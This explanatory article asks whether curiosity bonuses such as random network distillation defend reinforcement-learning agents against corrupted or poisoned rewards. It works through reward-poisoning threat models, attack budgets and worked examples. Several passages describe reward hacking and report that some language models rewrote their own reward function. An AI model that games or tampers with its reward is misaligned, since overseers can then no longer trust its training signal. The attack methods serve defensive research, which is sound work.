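# Curiosity bonuses as a defence against corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning, and their limits

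## Corrupted rewards and the argument that curiosity protects against them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and after each action it receives a number, called the reward, that grades how well it is doing. It gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for robots, game players, recommender systems and large language models. In each case the reward stands in for what the designer wanted. An agent trained on a false reward learns the wrong behaviour and often becomes very good at it.

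A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself and receives for reaching situations it has not met before. Researchers developed these bonuses for tasks in which the ordinary reward is too rare for the agent to learn by trial and error. The calculation does not use the task reward, so the bonus may also help when somebody corrupts that reward. It may still be sound, and it may keep the agent exploring long enough to find the right behaviour.

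### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

Training runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ (such as a chess position or the angles of a robot's joints), the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a new state and a reward $r_t$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of future rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expected sum when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. An agent with the correct Q-values for the best policy could act optimally just by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

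It starts without them and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, makes this correction after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate. Most of the trouble with false rewards is already visible in this line. A wrong $r_t$ goes straight into the estimate for the action just taken, and from there it leaks, through the term with $\gamma$, into the estimates for the states that lead up to it. The line also changes only one entry. About the actions it passed over, the agent learns nothing. (A neural network, which large tasks need in place of a table, blurs this a little, since a change to one estimate nudges its neighbours.)

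The agent must divide its time between exploitation, taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration, taking other actions to find out whether they are better. A common rule, $\epsilon$-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the best-looking one otherwise. Another approach adds a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried, and curiosity bonuses are one form of this approach.

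Suppose an agent has two levers, where A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0.5. The agent tries each once, but somebody has changed the first reward from A to −1. If the agent only exploits, always pulling the lever with the higher estimated reward, it will pull B forever. Its estimate for B is correct, but it will never correct its estimate for A because it will never pull A again. This is lock-in, in which a learner has stopped trying an option because early corrupted rewards made it look bad.

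### Four kinds of reward corruption

The true reward is the one the designer meant the agent to receive. The extrinsic reward is the number the agent actually receives from the environment or a human. The reward channel connects the two and includes the sensors, the code that turns readings into a score, the person or program that grades, and the network link. Standard treatments leave this channel out. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, point out that the usual mathematical set-up assumes secure access to feedback, although an agent that is part of the world can corrupt the processes that produce it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had earlier grouped sensor faults, bugs and hijacked channels together. They defined the reward corruption problem as learning to optimise the true reward, at least approximately,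 from reward data that may be corrupt.

Random noise is the mildest form of reward corruption. For example, a cleaning robot's dirt sensor may read slightly high on one pass and slightly low on the next. These errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out. If they are independent, the average of a hundred readings has about a tenth of the error of a single reading. Most reinforcement-learning methods can cope with this kind of noise.

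Systematic error pushes readings in the same direction each time, so repeated measurement doesn't remove it. If the sensor always reads a dark carpet as clean, a hundred visits to the carpet only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. The fault can be in the scoring code as well as the hardware. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues use as an example, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. Developers of language models call this kind of failure reward hacking, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites the documents that accompany recent frontier models as evidence that it is still common.

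In reward poisoning, an adversary corrupts rewards during training to change what the agent learns. The adversary doesn't necessarily have to break into the system. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that compliments a user and learns from the mood of the reply. An honest user would thank it, but a malicious user can feign anger, which the software decodes as a negative reward. The chatbot then becomes less likely to make a good remark.

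In reward tampering, the corruption comes from the agent's own actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions the hypothesis that social-media algorithms already do this by shifting users' emotional state so that they press "like" more often. The paper distinguishes tampering from gaming a badly written reward. The racing boat was gaming its reward, since it collected points that the code actually awarded and interfered with nothing. Tampering occurs in today's language models, but rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, in under one per cent of trials in environments held out from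 training.

There is no sharp line between tampering and systematic error. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues classifies this as sensory error, but it resembles tampering because the robot causes the fault by walking into the shower.

### What an attacker knows and how much it can change

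Any result about poisoning depends on a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, what it can alter and what it wants. In the work discussed here, the attacker sits between the environment and the agent and adds $\Delta_t$ to the reward at step $t$, without altering the states or actions.

Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the agent's whole table of Q-values at every step. They prove that, under mild conditions, an attack that adapts to this table can impose the attacker's chosen policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while an attack that ignores the table may need exponentially many. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume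 an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works and sees only the current state, action and reward. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) distinguishes a strong attacker, who sees the agent's action before choosing the corruption, from a weak one, who must choose it beforehand.

Some attackers want the agent to learn a particular policy. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five states stand in a row. Each move gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1, so the agent should walk right. The attacker wants it to move left at the left-hand end and bump into the wall. Other attackers, including the one in Xu and colleagues, only want the agent to do badly.

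The corruption budget limits all this, and it has two usual measures:

$$C = \text{the number of steps with } \Delta_t \neq 0, \qquad B = \max_t |\Delta_t|$$

$C$ is the number of altered rewards, and $B$ is the largest change to any one of them. Some papers instead use the total change over training, which is at most $B \times C$.

In Q-learning, changing the reward by at most the cap $B$ at every step can shift a long-run value by at most $B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = B/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$. If the best action's value in every state exceeds the second-best action's by more than twice this amount, the attacker cannot reverse their order, even by lowering one value and raising the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent then eventually settles on the right policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every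 action in every state.

The count $C$ is a poorer guide to damage, because so much depends on which rewards the attacker picks. Xu and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, for 600,000 steps with a standard algorithm named TD3. The attacker could alter one per cent of the rewards, by 25 at most. These are the average scores, over ten runs, of the best policy the agent found:

| Attack on Hopper (TD3), 1% of rewards altered | Best score on the true reward |
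|---|---|
| None | 3,502 |
| Same change at random moments | 3,482 |
| Penalty on selected actions | 159 |

The third attack generates a random policy and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the one that policy prescribes. This does no harm in many states, but in some the punished action is the one the task requires. The attack needs little corruption because the agent soon avoids the punished actions, and the attacker then rarely has to alter the reward. The attack deliberately causes lock-in, and Xu and colleagues describe the weakness they exploit in similar terms. They say that under attack, the algorithm does not sample enough and settles on a poor policy as if it were the best.

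### How to judge a defence

The test is how well a policy trained on corrupted rewards does on the true reward. The reward the agent receives can't be used to judge this, since the racing boat would score very well on it. Everitt and colleagues (2017) measure performance by regret, the gap in true reward between the agent and an ideal one that knows exactly which environment it is in. Xu and colleagues report the true score of the best policy seen at any point in training. This measure favours the learner, because an engineer who sees only corrupted rewards would have no sure way of identifying that policy.

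The attack also has to be a serious one. Flipping the sign of the reward, as the adversary does with some probability at goal states in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), can be too weak. When Xu and colleagues flipped rewards on Hopper within the same one-per-cent limit, the undefended agent still scored 3,157, about 90 per cent of its normal result, so even a worthless defence would look excellent against this attack. The choice of task can mislead in the same way. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that some tasks in a class with a linear structure are inherently robust. On these tasks, a successful attack on an unprotected ordinary learner requires an amount of corruption that grows in proportion to the length of training.

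Curiosity bonuses can also reduce performance when the reward is not corrupted. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that keep exploring in easy tasks where the task reward is plentiful, and that end up worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. A bonus that never fades also changes the task itself, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such a bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. Evaluations of curiosity as a defence therefore need to measure how much true reward it saves under corruption and how much it loses when there is none.

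### The argument in four premises

An agent with a curiosity bonus learns from a sum, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes as

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

where $r_t^{\mathrm{e}}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$ the intrinsic reward or curiosity bonus, and $\beta$ the bonus weight. The best-known bonus is random network distillation, or RND. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, describe it as a novelty signal built from a fixed random network and a second network that learns to predict the first one's output.

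Earlier work has also suggested that the way an agent explores might protect it. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) calls exploration methods that help an agent withstand deliberate attack "secure exploration", though the study it discusses there involved doctored observations, not doctored rewards. A suggestion by Xu and colleagues, in an appendix, comes closer. They suggest making exploration robust by treating possible corruption as extra uncertainty about each action, so that the agent still tries the important actions often enough. Their proposal uses estimates that explicitly allow for corruption, whereas an ordinary curiosity bonus does not allow for it.

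No published experiment appears to have trained an RND agent on poisoned rewards and compared it with the same agent without the bonus. The case for curiosity as a defence therefore depends on an argument with four premises.

1. **The bonus does not pass through the reward channel.** Extrinsic rewards come from outside, whereas the agent generates intrinsic ones itself, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) draws the distinction. RND works from the agent's observations alone. According to this premise, an attacker who rewrites $r_t^{\mathrm{e}}$ leaves the calculation of $r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$ exactly as it was.

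2. **The bonus keeps the agent visiting options that corruption made look bad.** Lever A has an estimate of −1 and the agent has left it alone. What it leaves alone stays unfamiliar, and unfamiliar things carry a high bonus. The claim is that $\beta\, r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$ outweighs the false estimate often enough to bring the agent back, so that lock-in never sets in.

3. **Those visits let the agent recover the right behaviour.** Going back to lever A is of no use unless the agent also comes to value it correctly. If every later payment from A is an honest 1 and the agent keeps a plain average, three more pulls raise its estimate from −1 to 0.5, level with B, and a fourth puts A ahead. The premise is that something like this happens in general: more visits bring better information about the true reward, and the final policy reflects it.

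4. **The bonus is not itself easy to corrupt.** The protection would be worth little if an adversary could steer the agent through its curiosity instead of through its reward. This premise holds that attackers, faulty sensors and the agent's own actions all have much less purchase on the bonus than they have on the extrinsic reward.

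## How the RND bonus is computed and mixed with the task reward

According to the first premise, an attacker who rewrites the task reward does not change the curiosity bonus. Checking this requires tracing the calculation from the agent's observation to its policy update. Burda, Edwards and colleagues developed RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) for video games in which even a perfect player may need hundreds of moves to get from one reward to the next.

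### From an observation to a bonus

RND uses two neural networks. Each takes the agent's latest observation $x$, such as a frame of the game, and turns it into a list of numbers. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. Its output means nothing in itself, but the same observation always gives the same output. The predictor $\hat f$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and training moves its output towards the target's. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

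$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1};\theta) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the agent enters a new room. For this frame the target network outputs (0.6, −0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.2). They differ by 0.5 and 0.4, so the bonus is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. After some training on frames from the room, the predictor outputs (0.5, −0.1). Both differences are now 0.1 and the bonus is 0.02, about a twentieth of its first value.

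This works because neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples rose. But the error isn't guaranteed to be high on unfamiliar inputs. A predictor that copied the target network perfectly would give a bonus of zero everywhere, including in places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues concluded from the digit experiment that ordinary training doesn't overgeneralise in this way, but Jeong and colleagues (2026) treat overgeneralisation in RND as a fault to repair.

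Burda and colleagues chose a fixed target so that training can, in principle, bring the predictor's error down. RND's target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the predictor is large enough to represent it. If a network has to predict something partly random, its error stays high however familiar the situation is, which is how a noisy TV can trap a curious agent.

The code rescales both the input frames and the bonus. The target network can't adapt to its inputs, so badly scaled frames could produce almost the same output every time. The code therefore subtracts a running mean from each pixel, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The starting values for the mean and standard deviation come from an agent acting at random. The raw errors also vary widely between games and during training, so the code divides the bonus by a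 running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, which is the discounted sum of bonuses. If that estimate were 0.5, the bonus of 0.41 would become 0.82.

The extrinsic reward appears nowhere in this calculation.

### Visit counts and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Older bonuses also shrink as the agent revisits a state. The simplest gives the agent $1/\sqrt{n}$ for entering a state it has visited $n$ times, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works when there are few enough states to list in a table. In a video game, almost every frame is slightly different, so nearly all the counts would stay at 0 or 1.

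Pseudo-counts get around this with a model that assigns a probability to each frame. Training the model once more on a frame raises its probability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, and the rise shows how familiar the frame already was. If the probabilities behaved like ordinary frequencies, they would satisfy $\rho = N/m$ and $\rho' = (N+1)/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the total number of observations. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

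$$N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which measures surprise about what happens next. One network learns to work out which action the agent took from the observations before and after it, so it has to pick out features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the bonus. In a 3-D maze where the agent had to find a vest about 270 steps away, the curious agent reached the goal in every run, and the same learner without curiosity never did. The curious agent still succeeded when Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise.

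ICM uses the action and two successive observations, while RND uses a single observation. ICM also learns its features from the agent's experience, so an attacker who changed where the agent went would change both the prediction error and the features used to measure it. RND's target network stays fixed whatever the agent does.

### One policy, two rewards

Burda and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. PPO makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning the outcome was better than the agent's value estimate.

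The RND agent keeps two value estimates, one for future extrinsic rewards and one for future bonuses, as separate outputs of one network. This lets the designer use a different discount factor for each (0.999 for the task and 0.99 for curiosity) and treat the end of a game differently. The extrinsic sum stops at game over. If it continued, the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The curiosity sum continues into the next game, because otherwise the risk of losing future bonuses could deter the agent from a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room. Continuing the curiosity sum also slightly supports premise 1. Game over is information about the task, and Burda and colleagues mention an argument that a bonus which stops there can leak this information to the agent.

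The two streams meet when the agent updates its policy. The paper gives coefficients of 2 for the extrinsic reward and 1 for the intrinsic, and *PPO RND*, an independent re-implementation, applies them to the advantages:

$$A_t = 2A_t^{\mathrm{e}} + A_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

This corresponds to a bonus weight $\beta$ of 1/2. A false reward is never a training target for the estimate of future bonuses. But it changes $A_t^{\mathrm{e}}$ and therefore $A_t$, which is used to train the only policy.

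This rough example uses rewards in place of advantages to keep the arithmetic short. The new room from earlier gives a scaled bonus of 0.82. If an attacker attaches a penalty of −1 to entering it, the agent's total is 2 × (−1) + 0.82 = −1.18, so the penalty outweighs the bonus even on the first visit. If the attacker keeps the penalty in place, the total falls to −1.96 once the room is familiar and the scaled bonus has dropped to 0.04.

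### Reward clipping

The penalty in that example was −1 because the original RND agent can't receive a lower extrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues clip the extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1 in all their experiments and leave the bonus unclipped. If the attacker changes the reward before it is clipped, a false penalty of −25 reaches the learner as −1.

Clipping limits the size of a corrupted reward, but it can still be as large as any true reward, because true rewards are clipped too. An attacker can turn a true reward of 1 into −1, or turn the 0 from an ordinary step into 1. In a game where true rewards are hundreds of steps apart, a few of these false rewards could easily outweigh them.

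The robustness result for Q-learning described earlier makes the same point. After clipping, the attacker can change any one reward by at most 2. With a discount factor of 0.999, this can shift a long-run value by up to 2/(1 − 0.999) = 2,000. The guarantee requires the best action to beat the second-best by more than twice that, or 4,000. But when all rewards lie between −1 and 1, all values lie between −1,000 and 1,000, and no two can differ by more than 2,000. The guarantee can never apply. (PPO is a different algorithm, so this is only a guide to what an RND agent would do.)

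Any protection that reward clipping gives is independent of curiosity. The plain PPO agent in the same paper also had its rewards clipped. If an experiment compared an RND agent with clipped rewards to an agent with neither clipping nor the bonus, any benefit from clipping would look like an effect of curiosity.

### What the bonus achieved on Atari games

RND became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores 24 rooms on the first level, collecting keys and avoiding traps. An early deep-learning agent had scored zero on it. The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human, and was the first to beat that human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. OpenAI, where Burda did the work, also reported a larger experiment with a mean of about 10,000 points over nine runs. In a smaller experiment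 that ran longer, one of ten runs found all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

The most relevant result for premise 1 came from agents that received no extrinsic reward. They consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21, so the bonus can drive exploration without a task reward. A false reward is a harder case than an absent one, though, because it steers the agent's behaviour.

Later work made the scores look less impressive. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested bonuses on 60 Atari games by adding them to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning with neural networks. The table shows these scores beside the original ones for the six games that Burda and colleagues used. The PPO agents trained on 1.97 billion frames and the Rainbow agents on 200 million, so the useful comparison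 is between the two columns for the same learner.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Rainbow with ε-greedy | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

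With PPO, the bonus greatly raised scores on three games. With Rainbow, it helped substantially only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a pseudo-count method from 2016 did about as well, with 5,028 points, and ICM scored 2,796. Over the full set of games, Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses improved a few scores and lowered others by roughly as much. On *Chopper Command*, which they class as easy to explore, RND cut the score from 12,578 to 2,675. Tuning the bonus on a set of mostly easy games didn't change the overall result, and neither, in general, did training for a billion frames, although RND did gain from the extra training on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

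The 2021 study didn't test the whole method that Burda and colleagues had published. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, states that its RND agent used only the bonus formula, without the other techniques that had mattered for the original scores. OpenAI also reported that small implementation details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could finish the level. The best bonus weight in the 2021 study was 0.00005, which can't be compared with the original 1/2 without knowing how each bonus was scaled. Two "RND agents" could therefore respond very differently to the same poisoned reward.

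Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may not need a bonus because it stores past experience and replays the important parts often, so it can learn from a rare event without going back to it. When rewards are corrupted, this replay might harm the agent, because Rainbow favours experiences it predicted badly. A false reward is likely to be one of them, so the agent might replay it more often than the true ones. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

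### What newer variants corrected

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify two faults in the RND bonus as a measure of novelty. Before training, the bonus should be the same for every state, but random differences between the two networks make some states look more novel than others. After long training, the errors are all small, so the bonus no longer distinguishes well between states the agent has visited often and those it has visited less often.

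Their method, distributional RND, uses many fixed target networks. At each visit to a state, the predictor trains on the output of one target chosen at random. One part of the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the average of all the targets, which evens out the accidents of any single network. The other part estimates how often the agent has been there. Suppose that for some state half of the targets give +1 and half give −1. After $n$ visits the best prediction is the average of $n$ coin flips, and the square of that average is $1/n$ in expectation. In general, if the targets have mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$,

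$$\frac{\hat f(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2}{\sigma^2(x)} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

and its square root gives the familiar count bonus $1/\sqrt{n}$. The estimate is noisy for small $n$, which is why Yang and colleagues keep the first part as well.

They measured the improvement on 100 randomly chosen datasets, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before training, the bonus's divergence from a uniform one was 0.038 with RND and 0.007 with the new method. After training, its divergence from $1/\sqrt{n}$ was 0.095 with RND and 0.048 with the new method. The new agent also scored higher than RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*.

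*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with a distribution of targets and adds a constraint that keeps the networks able to learn as the novelty signal changes. In its experiments, both changes were important for reliable exploration. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the random features but bases the bonus on information gain. With the bonus weight fixed at 0.5, this method did better than PPO without a bonus over 32 random seeds.

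These changes should help a curious agent notice which places it has neglected. They don't help it recognise a false reward, because their novelty signals, like RND's, contain no information about whether the reward is true.

### How far the first premise holds

Premise 1 is correct about the formula. Given the same observations and predictor weights, the bonus is the same whatever the attacker does to the extrinsic reward. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* describes bonuses of this kind as working "independently from the policy learning process", which is accurate for the calculation itself.

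The task reward affects the bonus indirectly, through the data the agent collects. The agent trains its predictor on a sample of the frames its policy has just collected, a quarter of them by default. The running statistics that scale the observations and the bonus come from the same experience. Because the policy learns from both rewards, a false task reward changes where the agent goes, and therefore changes the predictor's training data and the bonuses the agent later receives. Burda and colleagues rely on this connection when the task reward is accurate. OpenAI describes curiosity as leading the agent to new rooms and the extrinsic reward as bringing it back to them later.

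Suppose an attacker penalises the agent for going through a door. The predictor has never trained on frames from the rooms beyond, so those frames would give a large bonus. But the agent calculates a bonus only for frames it observes, and it learns to expect future bonuses only from those it has received. If the penalty keeps it away from the door, the large bonus has no effect, so the attacker has changed which bonuses the agent collects without altering the bonuses themselves.

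The attacker's influence on the bonus can also help the agent. If false rewards attract the agent to one room, the predictor trains heavily on that room and the bonus there falls, which makes other places relatively more attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the bonus and on how easily the agent can get past the penalty by chance.

Even an uncorrupted reward can keep an RND agent out of part of a game. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors. The agent usually uses them earlier, on doors that are easier to find and give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for the reward lost by waiting, and the agent rarely found the right strategy by chance. An attacker who corrupts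 the reward could presumably create the same situation on purpose.

An attacker could also influence the bonus more directly if the task displays its reward. OpenAI noted that, for an earlier curious agent that predicted the next frame, a change in the score could be rewarding only if the score appeared on the screen. RND also works from the screen image, so changing the displayed score would change the observation and therefore could change the bonus. The threat model used here rules this out, but a real system might not keep the reward and the observation fully separate.

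### Bonus weights that depend on the task reward

All of this assumes a fixed bonus weight. Designers have good reason to want an adjustable one, since the best value differs between tasks and a poor choice can ruin training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a scheme in February 2026 that learns a separate weight for each state. The agent trains on

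$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \alpha\,\beta(s_t)\,r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed overall strength, here 0.001, and a small network produces $\beta(s_t)$. After each batch of experience, the method calculates the discounted extrinsic return that followed each state. It then adjusts the network to increase the correlation between this return and the weighted bonus. States that tend to come before high returns get a larger weight and other states a smaller one. A penalty pulls all the weights towards 1, and a hard limit keeps them between 0.1 and 2.

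Nguyen and Nguyen tested this with ICM on five small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door with it. On four tasks, the agent learned faster and more steadily than it did with fixed weights. On the fifth, a large empty room with almost no reward until the agent reaches the goal, there was no correlation to learn from and the weights stayed near their starting value.

These tests used only uncorrupted rewards. If the rewards were poisoned, the scheme would seem to let the attacker manipulate the bonus as well, though this is an inference from the method and nobody appears to have tested it. An attacker who lowers the rewards that follow visits to a region makes the return from that region look poor. The correlation step should then reduce the bonus weight there, possibly to 0.1, a tenth of its reference value. The agent would lose most of its curiosity about the region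 the attacker wants it to avoid. False rewards in a worthless region could likewise raise the weight there, up to double the reference value.

The timing of an attack could matter too. In two of the tasks, the weights fell close to the minimum as the agent mastered the task. This is sensible when the reward is uncorrupted, but it would leave the agent with very little curiosity if an attack began late in training.

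Other adaptive schemes may share this weakness. Nguyen and Nguyen describe one that switches between several kinds of bonus according to the estimated task return, which a false reward would distort. The constrained method of Chen and colleagues reduces the bonus once exploration no longer seems necessary, so it could do this too early if corrupted rewards make a bad policy look good. With a fixed weight, false rewards can still change where the agent goes, but they can't reduce the weight given to the bonus.

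## When continued exploration can undo corruption

Premise 2 is that a curiosity bonus brings the agent back to options that false rewards have made look bad. Whether this happens depends on how large the bonus is, how many rewards the attacker can alter, and whether the bonus only ever shrinks. An example with three options is small enough to work out by hand.

### One false reward

Left always pays 1, right always pays 10, and a third option pays nothing. The agent tries each once, but an attacker changes the first payment from right to −10 and then leaves. From then on the agent picks the option with the highest score:

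$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. This simplifies RND. An RND agent keeps no counts, and its bonus for an untried option can fall just because the agent has seen similar ones. The agent in the example also knows what bonus it would get from an option it is neglecting, whereas an RND agent learns about bonuses only by collecting them. Both differences favour premise 2. (One difference works the other way: the PPO policy in the original RND agent picks its actions partly at random, so it may return to an option by luck.)

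With $\beta = 10$, right's score is −10 + 10 = 0. Left's score is always above 1, so the agent never tries right again, even though right is the best option. It does keep exploring the worthless third option, eventually choosing it 100 times, because that option's bonus stays above 1 until then.

With $\beta = 12$, right's score is 2. Left's score falls to 2 after 144 visits and the third option's after 36, so after about 180 steps the agent tries right again. By then the attacker has gone, and the agent receives the uncorrupted reward of 10. Right's average rises to 0 and its bonus is 8.5, so its score is far above the others, and the agent keeps choosing it from then on. The delay reduces the agent's total reward by about 1,650.

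The agent recovers only if the bonus weight exceeds 11, the gap between right's false average and left's true one. Just above that value, recovery is very slow. At $\beta = 11.1$ the agent chooses left more than 12,000 times before it returns to right, while at $\beta = 22$ four visits to left are enough.

### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

Lock-in can occur without an attacker. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses a general version called the hot stove effect. A learner that avoids whatever looks bad will correct its overestimates, because it keeps sampling those options, but its underestimates persist because it avoids the options that would correct them.

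The effect appears even if the learner only samples an option less instead of dropping it. In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive it draws ten more, and otherwise it draws one more. If the first two payoffs average 1, the expected final average is 1/6, because ten more payoffs dilute them. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, because only one more payoff dilutes them. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative average, although no payoff was corrupted. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it disappears as the number of samples grows.

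Because of this asymmetry, an attacker can alter fewer rewards by making right look bad than by making left look good. To make left look better than right by inflating left, it would have to alter the reward on every visit to left for as long as training lasts. If it makes right look bad instead, it has to alter rewards only until the agent stops going there, as in the attack on Hopper. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compares these two strategies for bandits, which are tasks like this one with several options and no changing state. Over $T$ steps, the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to $T$ if the attacker inflates its favourite option, but can grow only with $\log T$ if it makes the others look bad.

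### What a larger bonus weight costs

Suppose the attacker stays and changes every payment from right to −10. After $n$ visits right's score is $-10 + \beta/\sqrt{n}$, and the agent gives it up for good once this is no more than 1. That happens when

$$n \ge \left(\frac{\beta}{11}\right)^2$$

The attacker needs to alter two rewards when $\beta = 12$ and 100 when $\beta = 110$. But the larger weight also makes the agent explore more when nobody is attacking. The third option's bonus then stays above right's true value of 10 until the agent has visited that option 121 times.

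| Bonus weight β | Altered rewards needed to shut right out | Visits to the worthless option with honest rewards | Reward lost with honest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 22 | 4 | 5 | 104 |
| 55 | 25 | 31 | 652 |
| 110 | 100 | 121 | 2,560 |

The last column counts visits to both inferior options. All the figures are long-run totals, and the last few visits can take a very long time to happen. At $\beta = 110$ the attacker would need to alter only about 80 rewards in a run of 10,000 steps.

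The number of rewards the attacker must alter and the reward the designer loses when there is no attack both grow roughly with $\beta^2$. In this example, for each extra reward that a larger $\beta$ forces the attacker to alter, the designer loses about 25 in reward when there is no attack. That could be worthwhile if an attack is likely and the attacker can alter only a few rewards. If the attacker could alter only 50, an agent with $\beta = 110$ would return to right once the attacker reached that limit. After about 60 unaltered rewards, right's average would pass left's, and the agent would stay. At $\beta = 55$, the same attacker would succeed by altering 25 rewards.

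The figures also hold only if no false reward can be lower than −10. If the attacker could write −100, two altered rewards would defeat a weight of 110, and a single reward of −110 would be enough. So a large bonus weight protects the agent only if something else, such as reward clipping, limits the size of each false reward.

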